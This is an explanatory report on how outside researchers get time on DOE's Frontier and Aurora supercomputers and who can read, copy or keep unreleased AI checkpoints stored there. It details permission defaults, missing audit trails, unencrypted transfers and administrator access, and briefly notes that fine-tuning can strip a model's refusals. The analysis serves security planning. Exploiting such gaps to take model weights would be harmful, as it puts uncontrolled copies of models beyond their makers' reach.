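# Outside users of the US Energy Department's leadership supercomputers and the custody of unreleased AI checkpoints

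## What are the leadership computing facilities, and what is an unreleased checkpoint?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, two of the largest supercomputers open to outside researchers. Scientists from universities, companies and foreign institutions compete for time on them, and some use it to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training a large model can take weeks, and the software saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, along the way. On Frontier and Aurora, these are saved to government-owned storage shared by many unrelated projects, often before anyone has decided whether to publish the model. An unreleased checkpoint is one that its makers have not published, whether or not they plan to. Custody means who holds the checkpoint, who can read,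 copy or delete it, and who is responsible for it.

### The two facilities and their operators

DOE set up its Leadership Computing Facility in 2004 as one facility with two centres, one at Oak Ridge and one at Argonne. Martin (2024), in *Update on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility*, calls it "fully dedicated to open science" and says its role is to provide machines 10 to 100 times more powerful than those typically available for open research. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) began work in 2005 and had 1,954 users in fiscal year 2024, according to DOE Office of Science's *Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF)*. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) followed in 2006 and had 2,013 users in the same year, according to DOE Office of Science's *Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF)*. Both are what DOE calls user facilities, laboratory installations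 that take in outside researchers chosen by proposal. The main route in is INCITE, a yearly worldwide competition through which OLCF and ALCF gave 75 projects computing time for 2026.

The government owns the laboratories and the machines, but contractors run them. UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge for DOE (Abraham, 2024, *Frontier Architecture Overview*), and ALCF names UChicago Argonne, LLC as the manager of Argonne. The administrators who look after the file systems, where users may leave models, work for the contractor, and a user's university or company signs its agreement with the contractor.

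DOE also has supercomputers at its weapons laboratories, where the main work is classified. The largest is El Capitan, which TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the arm of DOE that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Frontier and Aurora are used for unclassified work, and their users log in remotely over the internet.

### Frontier and Aurora

A leadership supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. Each node has ordinary processors and several accelerators, the graphics chips (GPUs) that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training. The hardware figures below come from OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* and ALCF's *Aurora Machine Overview*, both undated, except those for Aurora's storage, which come from Kulyavtsev and McPheeters's April 2025 talk, *ALCF Site Update*. The speeds are from the November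 2026 ranking, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and a petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

| | Frontier (OLCF) | Aurora (ALCF) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,856 | 10,624 |
| Accelerators per node | 4 AMD MI250X, which software treats as 8 GPUs | 6 Intel Data Center GPU Max |
| GPUs in all | 78,848, as software counts them | 63,744 |
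| GPU memory per node | 512 GB | 768 GiB (about 825 GB) |
| Shared storage | Orion, 679 PB | Flare, 100 PB, and DAOS, 230 PB by design |
| Measured speed | 1.353 exaflops | 1.012 exaflops |

These numbers change over time. In February 2024 Abraham reported that Frontier had 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets, while the guide now lists 77 cabinets. The guide is also partly outdated, as one sample script still copies files from Alpine, the file system that Orion replaced. The two machines rank third and fourth in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). OLCF now also houses Lux, a newer machine that DOE and AMD developed together.

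For custody, the disks matter more than the processors. Frontier's nodes have small drives of their own, but a job has to request them and its owner has to move the results off afterwards. Anything a team wants to keep goes to Orion, a parallel file system, which is a large pool of disks that every node can reach. Different teams' checkpoints are therefore stored in separate directories on the same system. OLCF also connects Orion to its data transfer nodes and to a smaller cluster called Andes, so people who are not using Frontier can reach a file written by a Frontier job if its permissions allow it.

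Aurora has two such pools, Flare and DAOS. When ALCF awards a project time, it creates a directory for the project on Flare or on an older twin that serves its other machines. DAOS is much faster, but it was still partly under construction in April 2025, when Kulyavtsev and McPheeters counted 128 of its 1,024 servers in production for users and expected the production system to grow to about 800. Projects request their own space on DAOS. ALCF's undated *DAOS Overview* describes an initial test set-up whose contents the facility will eventually wipe, after a warning, when it enlarges the system.

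### What a checkpoint contains

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are essentially long lists of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training consists of repeatedly showing the model data, measuring its error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment during training.

A checkpoint usually holds more than the weights. It also stores values used by the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight. The most common optimizers, Adam and its relatives, keep two values for every weight: a running average of the recent nudges and a running average of their squares. Without these, a restarted run would take poorly chosen steps until the averages built up again. A full checkpoint also records the number of steps so far, the place reached in the training data and the state of the random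 number generator, which take up almost no space.

The size of a checkpoint's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Training commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, which comes to 280 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, a large model by academic standards. Running the model requires only 16 bits per weight, or 140 gigabytes.

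- Weights alone, at two bytes each: 70 billion × 2 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.
- Weights at four bytes, plus two optimizer values at four bytes: 70 billion × 12 = 840 billion bytes, or 840 GB.

The training team therefore needs a copy six times the size of the one a user or thief needs. Each additional billion parameters adds 2 GB to the smaller copy and 12 GB to the full one.

Long training runs produce many checkpoints, mostly so that work can resume after an interruption or error. A training job runs across hundreds or thousands of nodes, and the failure of one can stop the job and lose all progress since the last save. Shared supercomputers also run jobs from a queue with time limits, so a run of several weeks has to stop and resume many times. Training can also go wrong gradually, and a team that notices on Thursday that the error has been climbing since Tuesday needs to go back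 to Monday's copy. Some researchers also keep intermediate checkpoints to study how an ability emerges.

A hundred full checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model would fill 84 TB, more than the 50 TB that OLCF allots to a project's shared working area on Orion. Teams can delete most of the checkpoints or remove the optimizer state. Removing it reduces the total for all hundred to 28 TB, or to 14 TB if they also cut the weights to 16 bits. Either way, a training run typically leaves scattered files in various states of completeness, and several dozen of them may count as "the model".

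Scientific computing had checkpoints long before AI did, and its checkpoints can be far bigger. Kulyavtsev and McPheeters describe a test in which HACC, a code that simulates galaxy formation, wrote a 25 TB checkpoint from 512 Aurora nodes at about 1 TB a second. That checkpoint is about 30 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model's full checkpoint. On a system with this kind of disk traffic, 140 GB going out over the network would probably not look odd.

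### Why custody may matter, and why it often does not

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. For 2026, a University of Michigan project received a million node-hours on Aurora (a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour) to build foundation models for materials, which are large general models that others can adapt to particular tasks. That is equivalent to using all of Aurora for about four days. Someone who obtained the finished weights would have the result without doing that computing. They could run the model on far less hardware, since the 140 GB in the worked example fit in the GPU memory of a single node of either machine. They could also adapt it to uses its makers never considered through fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on a small, specialised set of data and also takes comparatively little computing.

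A checkpoint may also be more likely to answer dangerous requests than the model its makers eventually release. Developers of chat models first train them to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A copy saved before the second stage has the model's knowledge but not its refusals. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals from a finished model too, so an early checkpoint saves a capable intruder little more than that step. The worry is stronger when the makers have not yet tested the model at all and nobody knows what it can do.

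A copy of the weights also cannot be recalled. A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, but once the weights are on somebody else's disk, deleting the original does not affect the copy. Because copying leaves the original intact, the makers may never learn that it happened. Publication is irreversible too, but the makers choose it and have the chance to examine the model first.

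Most projects at the two facilities, however, are meant to produce published research, about 500 peer-reviewed articles a year according to the DOE Office of Science. ALCF (2025) lists among the year's highlights AERIS, a weather model trained on Aurora that gave stable forecasts out to 90 days; the Michigan group's models of battery materials; and language models that a Cambridge team adapted to answer questions about materials. A weather model has no refusals that could be removed. If someone copied AERIS partway through training, the likely harm would be a head start for a rival group, and perhaps not even that, since the half-trained model would forecast less well. Some teams also release their data, as did the cosmologists who ran a pair of dark-energy simulations on Aurora.

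These teams do not necessarily publish their checkpoints. A team can publish a paper without the weights, and even one that releases its final model has little reason to release the forty or so copies saved before it. Most checkpoints on an open-science machine are therefore probably unreleased simply because nobody wants them. Unreleased checkpoints include both files whose release would not matter and files worth protecting, and nothing on the disk shows which are which.

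Some of the 2026 awards are harder to classify. Qubit Pharmaceuticals has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for drugs that act on RNA. As a drug company, it may well want to keep those models private, at least until it has filed its patents. A University of Chicago project has 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to design new proteins from instructions in plain language. Even if its leader intends to publish everything, a model that designs working proteins on request calls for more thought before its weights get out than a weather model does, because it might also help someone design a harmful protein.

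### Three questions about custody

Whatever the model, custody comes down to who can read the checkpoint, who may keep it, and who answers for it.

Who can read a checkpoint depends first on file permissions and project membership, but administrators can override the permissions. In the second half of 2023, Kulyavtsev and McPheeters report, ALCF staff moved every project's data off a file system called Grand because they thought it too risky to attach their main production storage to a machine as new as Aurora. They moved 14,852 TiB in about 2.5 billion files, using jobs with escalated privileges, and waited a few weeks before deleting the originals. This was proper maintenance, but it meant that the facility made a second copy of any checkpoint on Grand at the time, and both copies existed for a while.

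Who ends up holding an unreleased checkpoint depends partly on the facilities' storage rules. ALCF does not back up Flare, and it makes users responsible for copying anything critical to tape or elsewhere. OLCF purges files older than 90 days from Orion. These rules are sensible on shared disks, but they lead careful teams to make more copies, each with its own custodian, on the facility's tape archive, on a university cluster, or perhaps on a collaborator's machine in another country. When a doctoral student leaves the project, the facility can close the account but cannot reach the 140 GB on the student's own drive.

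Who is responsible for a checkpoint is the least settled question, because the people involved work for different employers. DOE owns the disks, and the contractor administers them. A university or company employs the researchers, and one of them, the principal investigator, leads the project and approves its members. OLCF leaves much of the judgement to users. Its guide instructs them to keep sensitive information out of file names and job scripts, and directs those with health records or data under the arms-export rules to a separate protected system. A checkpoint does not obviously belong in either class, so it will normally go to Orion with everything else unless someone on the project decides otherwise.

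## Who gets time on Frontier and Aurora, and who decides?

Outside researchers get time on Frontier and Aurora by competing in one of two DOE programmes, INCITE and the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), or by asking one of the facilities for a small grant of Director's Discretionary time. Many teams start with a discretionary grant to test their code and then apply for a large award. Each route has different reviewers and criteria. The proposal matters for custody because it is usually the first account of a planned model that anyone outside the team sees.

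### INCITE

The two facilities jointly run INCITE, which awards up to 60 percent of the time they can allocate. Any researcher or research organisation in the world may apply, and Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) names industry alongside universities and government laboratories. The 2027 call opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June.

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* contains the rules for that round. Applicants send one PDF with a one-page summary, a narrative of up to 15 pages, a table of milestones, a staffing and management plan, and short CVs. They may ask for one to three years on either machine or both. INCITE expects most awards to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine, and anyone who wants more must make an explicit case. It may reject requests below a fifth of the average award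 (roughly 150,000 node-hours, based on the 2026 figures) as too small. It makes exceptions, for instance for computer scientists who need most of the machine for a short time.

INCITE is for projects that need a computer of this size. A typical project should use about 20 percent or more of some resource, such as the nodes, memory or disks, although a large set of smaller runs can also qualify. On Frontier, 20 percent of the nodes is about 1,970. INCITE treats AI training as a normal use, like simulation. It also asks applicants for measurements showing that their own code runs well at scale, preferably on the actual problem. Newcomers therefore have to get access to the machine before applying. Someone who started the day the call opened had 68 days to get a trial account, run the tests and write the proposal.

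Review takes about four months. In the process INCITE (2025) describes for the 2026 awards, panels of international experts, one for each scientific discipline, assess the proposals, and staff at each facility judge whether the team is technically ready. An awards committee then makes the final choice based on both. The instructions for 2027 call potential scientific impact "the predominant determinant for awards". Companies also describe the expected economic or strategic benefit to their business, which the panel can consider alongside scientific impact.

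For 2026 the committee received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. It chose 75, which INCITE announced on 17 November 2025. Fourteen of the awards went to an early-career track for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. The committee sets aside 10 percent of the time for this track. INCITE does not appear to have announced the 2027 awards by early October 2026. If it follows last year's timetable, it will announce them in mid-November.

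Winning an award does not automatically give researchers accounts. Each user's institution needs a user agreement with the laboratory, the principal investigator approves each member of the project, and the laboratory screens foreign nationals before they log in. The scientific reviewers play no part in that screening, and they choose projects before anyone has checked who will have accounts. INCITE tells applicants to leave citizenship, birthdates and home addresses out of their CVs. Reviewers can often guess citizenship anyway, because they see where each lead researcher trained and works, and a list of all his or her collaborators from the past five years.

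### ALCC

DOE runs the ALCC competition itself. Its Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme (ASCR), which oversees both leadership facilities, selects the projects each year, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. Under DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27, scientists from universities, industry and government agencies can apply without DOE sponsorship. DOE favours high-risk, high-payoff work close to its own mission, work that responds to national emergencies, and projects that bring new people to leadership computing. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2026-2027 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge* lists economic competitiveness among the national interests that ALCC serves, so companies can make an economic case to which INCITE's scientific panels might give less weight.

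The ALCC calendar is offset from INCITE's by half a year. Proposals for 2026–27 were due on 26 January 2026, DOE planned to decide in late May, and the time runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reports that applicants now submit once, with no preliminary proposal, and can ask for up to three years, though they must submit a renewal for the second and third. DOE also takes back a percentage of each project's unused hours on 1 November and 1 March and gives them to other projects. That rule probably affects AI training more than most simulation, because a team building a large model tends to spend its first months preparing data and making small test runs, which leaves most of its hours unused when DOE takes back its percentage.

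The most recent ALCC round with published figures appears to be 2025, when the Department of Energy (2025) announced more than 38 million node-hours for 56 projects, 25 of which received time at Argonne. The average is about 680,000 node-hours, close to a typical INCITE award, although the Office of Science describes ALCC awards as small to medium. The total also covers other DOE machines, and node-hours on different computers are not equivalent. For example, the first sheet in DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025) describes a materials project led from Oak Ridge, with partners at North Carolina State University and time at both Oak Ridge and DOE's computing centre in Berkeley.

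### Director's Discretionary time

Each facility awards its own small grants of computing time and takes applications on its own website. INCITE's instructions direct newcomers to those sites for benchmarking and "startup" accounts, which let a team measure how its code performs before applying for more time. The instructions do not include the size of these grants or how long approval takes.

The share can be estimated from the other two programmes. The awards in INCITE's 2026 project fact sheets add up to 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier. If that is 60 percent of the allocatable time, the total is about 63 million. Frontier's 9,856 nodes running all year would provide 86 million, so "allocatable" leaves out a good deal, presumably for maintenance, failures and idle nodes. The DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* estimates ALCC's time for 2025–26 at 20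 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora.

- Frontier: 63 million − 37.6 million for INCITE − 20 million for ALCC leaves about 5 million, or 8 percent.
- Aurora: 49 million − 29.3 million for INCITE − 16 million for ALCC leaves between 3 and 4 million, or 7 percent.

By this calculation, ALCC gets about a third of the time on each machine and discretionary grants get somewhat less than a tenth. The estimate is rough, because the two programmes' years overlap by only six months and ALCC's hours are also estimated. Even so, the facility itself awards the 5 million discretionary node-hours, which equal about seven median INCITE awards. Trial runs also leave checkpoints. Most are small and half-trained, but a team testing whether its code can train a large model has to start training one.

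### Who won time for 2026

The table below groups the 75 INCITE projects by the first institution listed for each principal investigator on the fact sheets. Rick Stevens, for example, is listed under both Argonne and the University of Chicago, and his project is counted as Argonne's. The node-hours are sums of the awards on the sheets, in rounded millions.

| Lead institution | Projects | Frontier | Aurora |
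|---|---|---|---|
| US universities | 38 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| DOE laboratories | 24 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Foreign institutions | 6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Companies | 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Other US institutions | 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| All | 75 | 37.6 | 29.3 |

The "other" group consists of NASA, the American Museum of Natural History and the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. Three of the 75 projects, one of them foreign-led, have time only on Polaris. The count may be off by one or two, because INCITE also announced a Polaris award to William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but the set has no sheet for that award.

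Half of the Frontier awards are 700,000 node-hours or less, and the largest is 1.4 million. The Aurora awards vary more. The smallest is 100,000 node-hours, for a project that does most of its work on Frontier, and the largest is 3 million, for AuroraGPT, a programme of language models for science that Stevens leads. Nineteen of the 75 projects are renewals, so about a quarter of the teams were already using the machines.

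Foreign-led projects hold about 6 percent of the hours on the two large machines. Besides Sorbonne University, the lead institutions are University College London, the Australian National University, the University of Melbourne, the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain and the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Counting only lead institutions understates how international the user base is. Fifteen of the 69 US-led projects list at least one co-investigator at a foreign institution, including the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, the French atomic energy commission and Academia Sinica in Taiwan. In total, someone abroad helps lead 21 projects, and the sheets leave out the students and postdocs who do much of the computing.

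Companies likewise partner on more projects than they lead. In the four company-led projects, JPMorgan Chase is simulating a quantum algorithm, GE Aerospace is studying a new type of aircraft engine, and General Atomics and Type One Energy are both working on fusion plasmas. None of the four mainly aims to train a large AI model. Nine more projects have co-investigators from companies, including AstraZeneca, AbbVie, AMD and Nvidia.

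At least nine sheets describe building or training a foundation model or a large language model, and six of those projects have a leader at a DOE laboratory. The exceptions are the University of Michigan's materials models, the University of Chicago's protein model and the Sorbonne project. So outsiders who train large models on these machines mostly work on teams led by a government laboratory, whose staff make many of the decisions about the checkpoints. A Berkeley scientist is an outsider at Oak Ridge but works for the same department.

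### The Sorbonne and Qubit award

The award of 1.3 million Aurora node-hours for models of RNA-targeting drugs is the clearest case of combined foreign and commercial use, but INCITE's documents name different leaders for it. The November 2025 announcement credits the award to Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals. The fact sheet names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as principal investigator, with Kevin Gasperich and Krystel El Hage of Qubit and Louis Lagardere of Sorbonne as co-investigators, and does not mention Benali. Perhaps the leadership changed after the announcement, or one of the documents is wrong. This matters for custody because the leader, who approves the project's members, would be a company employee if it is Benali and a university researcher in Paris if it is Piquemal.

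The team studies riboswitches, small stretches of RNA that turn genes on or off when they bind a particular molecule or metal ion. Some are possible targets for antibiotics and cancer drugs. The team first uses quantum Monte Carlo, a very accurate but computationally demanding way to calculate how electrons behave, to build a library of how RNA interacts with magnesium, calcium and zinc. They then train their existing foundation model, FeNNix-Bio, on the results. Much of the 1.3 million node-hours therefore probably goes to generating the data, so the figure would be a poor measure of the computing used to train the model.

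The sheet promises researchers everywhere "a publicly accessible computational platform" for predicting which drugs will work. That weakens the suspicion that a drug company would keep the whole product to itself. The weights could still stay private, because a team can let the public query a model without releasing it. The dataset might also be more valuable than the weights, since a rival could use it to train its own model.

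### What applicants say about the finished model

INCITE's instructions for 2027 contain no question about how a team will secure the model it trains. Checkpoints appear only in a list of performance optimisations, which includes "workflow tools for ensemble runs, checkpointing etc." For each milestone, applicants estimate how many terabytes they need on the shared file system and in the archive, and for how long. They must also justify any plan to keep more than a petabyte on the shared system at once. A hundred full checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would take up 84 terabytes, so a team could keep almost 1,200 of them there before having to justify the storage.

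The staffing plan is the part of the application that comes closest to covering custody, but it is about keeping the work going. Applicants describe "potential personnel turnover that may occur during the project" and how they would replace anyone who left. Nothing in the instructions prompts them to say what a departing member may take along, who may download the weights, whether the team will test the model before releasing it, or whether it plans to release it at all.

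The instructions do link to each facility's data policy, and INCITE publishes separate templates, a list of the questions reviewers use and an overview of its policies. A question about security could be in one of those. But the instructions specify the contents and length of each section of the proposal, and none has an obvious place for the answer.

There is a reasonable case for leaving checkpoint custody out of proposal reviews. The panels consist of specialists in fields such as astrophysics and chemistry, who can judge a simulation of black holes but are poorly qualified to judge access controls. Most of the 75 projects will not train a model worth stealing. The facilities' storage rules and contracts already apply to every project, so an applicant's promise in a proposal might add little.

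Rules that apply to everyone take no account of what a particular model is, but the proposal does. Silvia Crivelli's project at Lawrence Berkeley, which has time on both machines, trains language models on more than 20 years of health records from millions of US veterans. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, so her checkpoints may need as much protection as the records. Azton Wells of Argonne plans a model of whole chromosomes "across all domains of life", and his project's public summary lists biosecurity among the uses. Both teams may have careful plans for protecting their checkpoints that they would not put in a one-page public summary. But under the current instructions, a team can win a million node-hours without giving a written plan to the people who grant the time.

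INCITE's emphasis on impact may also push teams towards openness before anyone has thought about release. Several of the 2026 sheets promise public results, and Daniel Jacobson's team at Oak Ridge, which is training a language model on networks of genes and proteins, says its models will be open for scientific use. Funders should want this for most science, but it gives a team with doubts about publishing its weights some reason to leave those doubts out of its proposal. ALCC's published aims concern DOE's mission, national emergencies and bringing in new users, and do not cover what happens to the results either.

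## Who can read, copy or inherit a checkpoint on Frontier and Aurora?

At both facilities, the researcher who made a checkpoint is never the only person who can read it. The others are:

- other members of the project, by default at ALCF, and at OLCF when the file is in a shared directory;
- other users of the machine, if the permissions on the file and on the directories above it are loose enough;
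- administrators with root privileges, which override file permissions, and at OLCF authorised vendor staff with the same privileges;
- government officials, to whom either facility may disclose files;
- at ALCF, anyone with whom the principal investigator (PI) shares a directory over the internet.

The example below is again the 70-billion-parameter model, with a full checkpoint of 840 GB and weights of 140 GB.

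### Saving the checkpoint on Frontier

Both machines use Unix file permissions. Each file and directory has an owner and a group, and each project has a group of its own. A three-digit code sets what the owner, the group and everyone else can do. For a directory, 7 allows listing it, entering it and changing its contents, 5 allows only listing and entering, and 0 allows no access.

Version 20.02 of the Data Management Policy, which OLCF requires every user to accept, gives each project three kinds of working space on Orion:

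| Area | Permissions | Who can read | Who can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Work | 700 | One project member | The same member |
| Project Work | 770 | All project members | All project members |
| World Work | 775 | Any user of the system | All project members |

A training job runs under the account of whoever submitted it and saves to the directory the script specifies. Member Work is the most private choice, but nobody else can resume the run if the submitter falls ill. A team sharing the work of a run that lasts several weeks will probably use Project Work, where everyone on the project can copy the weights.

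World Work is for data that a team wants to share with other projects. Its 775 permission code applies to the directory, so a member can still restrict access to an individual file inside it. But one wrong path in a job script could make a checkpoint accessible to up to about 2,000 people, based on OLCF's 2024 user count. Projects subject to export controls avoid that risk because they get no World Work area, according to OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* as of May 2026.

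Each area has a quota of 50 TB, enough for 59 full checkpoints of the example model. Teams can request more, and a council at OLCF reviews the requests weekly.

OLCF does not back up these areas, and it deletes files that nobody has used for 90 days. *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (2026), by Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, who run storage at Oak Ridge, describes the process. Software scans Orion for files whose three timestamps, which record when the file was last read, when its contents last changed and when properties such as its permissions last changed, are all more than 90 days old. Before deleting a file, the software checks the timestamps again and leaves the file alone if they have changed. The engineers expected such changes to be rare, but they happen fairly often, partly because the engineers themselves sometimes rewrite files across different disks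 to free up the fastest storage, which is one of the main causes. They now run a second copy of the software that sweeps a project several times to catch files the first one missed.

An abandoned checkpoint therefore usually disappears about three months after its last use, and occasionally later. A checkpoint can stay indefinitely if it is read every month, even if only by a script that re-tests old models. OLCF also grants temporary exemptions from the purge. Researchers who want to be sure an old copy is gone should delete it themselves.

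### Saving the checkpoint on Aurora

ALCF does not divide project space in this way. ALCF's *Data Policy*, which has no version number or date, gives each project's directory on Flare a default quota of 1 TB, enough for one full checkpoint but not two. A project can exceed its soft limit for seven days, but a job that reaches the hard limit fails while saving. ALCF negotiates quotas case by case, and a team training a model of this size would need to ask for far more than the default. That request may be how the facility first learns how large the model's files will be.

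ALCF warns users that new files are readable by the group and by the world by default. It makes users responsible for setting the umask, the value that determines a new file's initial permissions. If a user keeps the default, a job writes a checkpoint whose own permissions let any ALCF user read it.

A world-readable file may still be out of other users' reach, because opening a file on a Unix system also requires permission to pass through every directory above it. ALCF tells people who want to share files from their home directories to open the top level first, so home directories start out closed. Neither those instructions nor ALCF's data policy gives the permissions of project directories. The policy does describe project space as accessible to team members who have an ALCF account, which suggests that the top level is closed to everyone else. But it would be odd for ALCF to warn that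 files are world-readable by default if outsiders could never reach them. Other projects are most likely locked out, but a team should check before saving anything it wants to protect, by running `ls -ld` on the project directory to see its permissions.

ALCF automatically adds each new project member to the project's Unix group, which lets them read project data and write to the project directory. It sets no limit on the number of members. The PI approves them and can authorise other members, called "proxies", to do so too. A student who joins to draw graphs gets the same access to the weights as the person training the model. Write access to a directory also normally lets people delete or rename the files directly inside it, even ones they do not own. Members who want a private area like OLCF's Member Work can create a subdirectory and set its permissions to 700.

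Many teams will save to DAOS, which ALCF offers for checkpointing. Projects typically request 100 TB or more of DAOS space, called a pool, according to ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* as of February 2026. A 100 TB pool would hold roughly a hundred full checkpoints of the example model, allowing for the spare blocks that protect against failed servers. In a test that ALCF (2025) reported in November, about 8,100 nodes wrote a 416 TB checkpoint to their own memory and then copied it to DAOS in 111 seconds while the computation continued. With this method, each save exists briefly in both node memory and DAOS. The example model would need only a tiny fraction of the capacity used in the test.

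In a talk before Aurora opened to users, ALCF (2023) explained that DAOS uses access-control lists, which name who may do what, and that all users on a project would get full rights to its pool. These lists, rather than Unix permissions, decide who can open a pool. A pool can therefore be even more communal than a directory on Flare. At a training course in August 2025, ALCF (2025) gave all attendees a single pool, told them to store only data they were willing to share, and warned that someone could delete it. A project pool has fewer members, but they have much the same power over one another's files.

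### Encryption

ALCF does not encrypt data on its disks, so anyone who got past the permissions or got hold of the storage itself could use the weights. OLCF's data policy lists file permissions, access lists on the archive and checks for corrupted data as its protections, but not encryption.

Researchers can encrypt files themselves, which works well for storing a finished model. Encryption helps less during training, because the job needs the key to read the checkpoint whenever it resumes. An administrator of the machine could then get the key, or copy the weights from memory while the job is running.

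A DAOS outage shows how a team can lose control of files that still exist. ALCF's *Aurora DAOS Cluster Available*, an undated notice that was online by October 2025, told users that the system was running again on new servers after going down in June. ALCF had recreated their pools, but their earlier data was unavailable while the hardware maker HPE finished analyzing the old servers. A team with a checkpoint on those servers could not read or delete it. ALCF did not say whether HPE's staff could read users' files. Reconstructing a file from a few disks would be hard because DAOS spreads each file over many servers.

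### Administrators and officials

Both facilities give some staff root privileges so that they can repair the shared file systems. OLCF employees and authorised vendor staff with these privileges can read everything on its systems and log in as other users. OLCF does not name the vendors or say how many people have this access. ALCF's administrators can also open or copy any file and assume a user's identity.

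OLCF promises that its employees will generally not discuss a user's data with unauthorised people or give anyone except the file's owner access to it. It makes exceptions when the owner asks to transfer the file and when it suspects misuse, crime or a security breach. The promise mentions only employees, although vendor staff have the same technical access. Vendor staff may well be bound by similar terms in their contracts, but users cannot tell from the policy.

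ALCF says that its staff do not view or change project data unless a PI or project member directs them to help with a problem, but it also lists occasions when they might look anyway. Staff keep copies of the output, error and log files from every job and may read them to find out why a job failed. When someone asks for help, even in person, staff may open files with elevated privileges if they need to. Training scripts often print samples of the model's writing as they run, so if a model is trained on private data, its logs may need protecting as well as its weights.

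Users have no obvious way to check whether staff keep to these limits. ALCF states that there is "no audit trail for access, touching, or moving data". This statement appears in a paragraph about administrators and could apply only to them or to everyone. Either way, if an administrator copied the example model's weights, ALCF would have no record of who opened the file to give the PI. The file system records when someone last read a file, but not who. OLCF reserves the right to monitor all activity but does not tell users whether it logs who opens each file.

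Argonne National Laboratory's *Information Technology Access Agreement* (2024) limits administrator rights to people with a documented need and allows them to log in as administrators only for administrative work. Argonne also warns that it may monitor any activity on its systems. Network monitoring might catch an unusual transfer out of the building, but would be less likely to catch someone copying a file from one directory to another, which administrators do legitimately when they move projects between file systems.

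Government access is broader still. Under OLCF's Computing Policy, version 12.10, users have no expectation of privacy. UT-Battelle, the contractor, may open any file and disclose what it finds to authorised individuals or investigative agencies without telling the user first. This right lasts while the user has access and for three years afterwards. ALCF says its systems and every file on them are open to inspection, copying and disclosure to Argonne, DOE and law enforcement staff, and to authorised officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". Warnings like these are common on federal computers, and neither facility describes passing on a user's model. But the facilities' promises about staff do not limit these disclosures, and a company could not rely on either machine to keep a model secret from every government.

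### Logging in

To use somebody else's permissions, a person first has to log in as them. OLCF requires a personal PIN and a one-time code from a small token. It mails the token when someone applies for an account, asks the applicant to verify their identity, and activates the token once it has approved the account. It disables an account immediately if it finds evidence that more than one person is using it, and it disables accounts left unused for six months. All users must reapply every year.

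ALCF's terms are similar. Its *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory’s Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026), dated 18 May, requires a passcode token for remote logins and forbids group accounts and the sharing of accounts or tokens. Users promise to keep their own computers free of malware and to report security breaches. PIs and proxies are responsible for overseeing everyone on the project. ALCF can change these terms without prior notice.

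One-time codes make a stolen password useless on its own. The ban on shared accounts also matters for custody, because file ownership means little if several people use one login. Neither measure does much to stop copying by a member who is entitled to read the checkpoint, or by an attacker who controls that member's laptop while a session is open.

### Taking a copy out

Researchers routinely move results off both machines. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, the example model's weights would take about 19 minutes to download and the full checkpoint just under two hours. Both facilities also have dedicated machines for much faster transfers. Their data policies don't require a member to ask the PI before downloading a checkpoint.

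The usual tool is Globus, a service that manages large file transfers between institutions. ALCF warns that Globus encrypts the instructions for a transfer by default but not the data, so anyone able to intercept the traffic could read the weights. Users can avoid this by ticking "encrypt transfer", using scp, an older command-line tool that always encrypts, or encrypting the file before they send it. OLCF requires encrypted transfers only for sensitive data, and it makes the owners of information responsible for deciding what is sensitive. A team that has never thought of its checkpoint as sensitive would have no reason to turn on encryption.

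OLCF also warns that Globus does not preserve file permissions, and that files arrive readable by the owner, the group and everyone else. If a researcher restricts a checkpoint to herself and then uses Globus to move it to Kronos, OLCF's archive, only the permissions on the directories above the copy keep other users out. One OLCF table lists the project's shared directory on Kronos as 770, which excludes outsiders, and another lists it as 755, which would let in any user of the archive. The first is more likely, since 755 would also stop project members from adding files at the top level of a directory meant for them to share. But if the second is correct, other projects can read a private checkpoint that someone archives there through Globus.

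Members can also use Globus to access Aurora's storage. ALCF's *Transferring Files through Globus* explains how to run a personal version of Globus on a login node, which the facility requires for transfers to or from Aurora's home directories. The program exposes only the home directory by default, but one extra setting adds the project directory. The member must sign in with a one-time password during setup, after which the files are available through the member's own Globus account.

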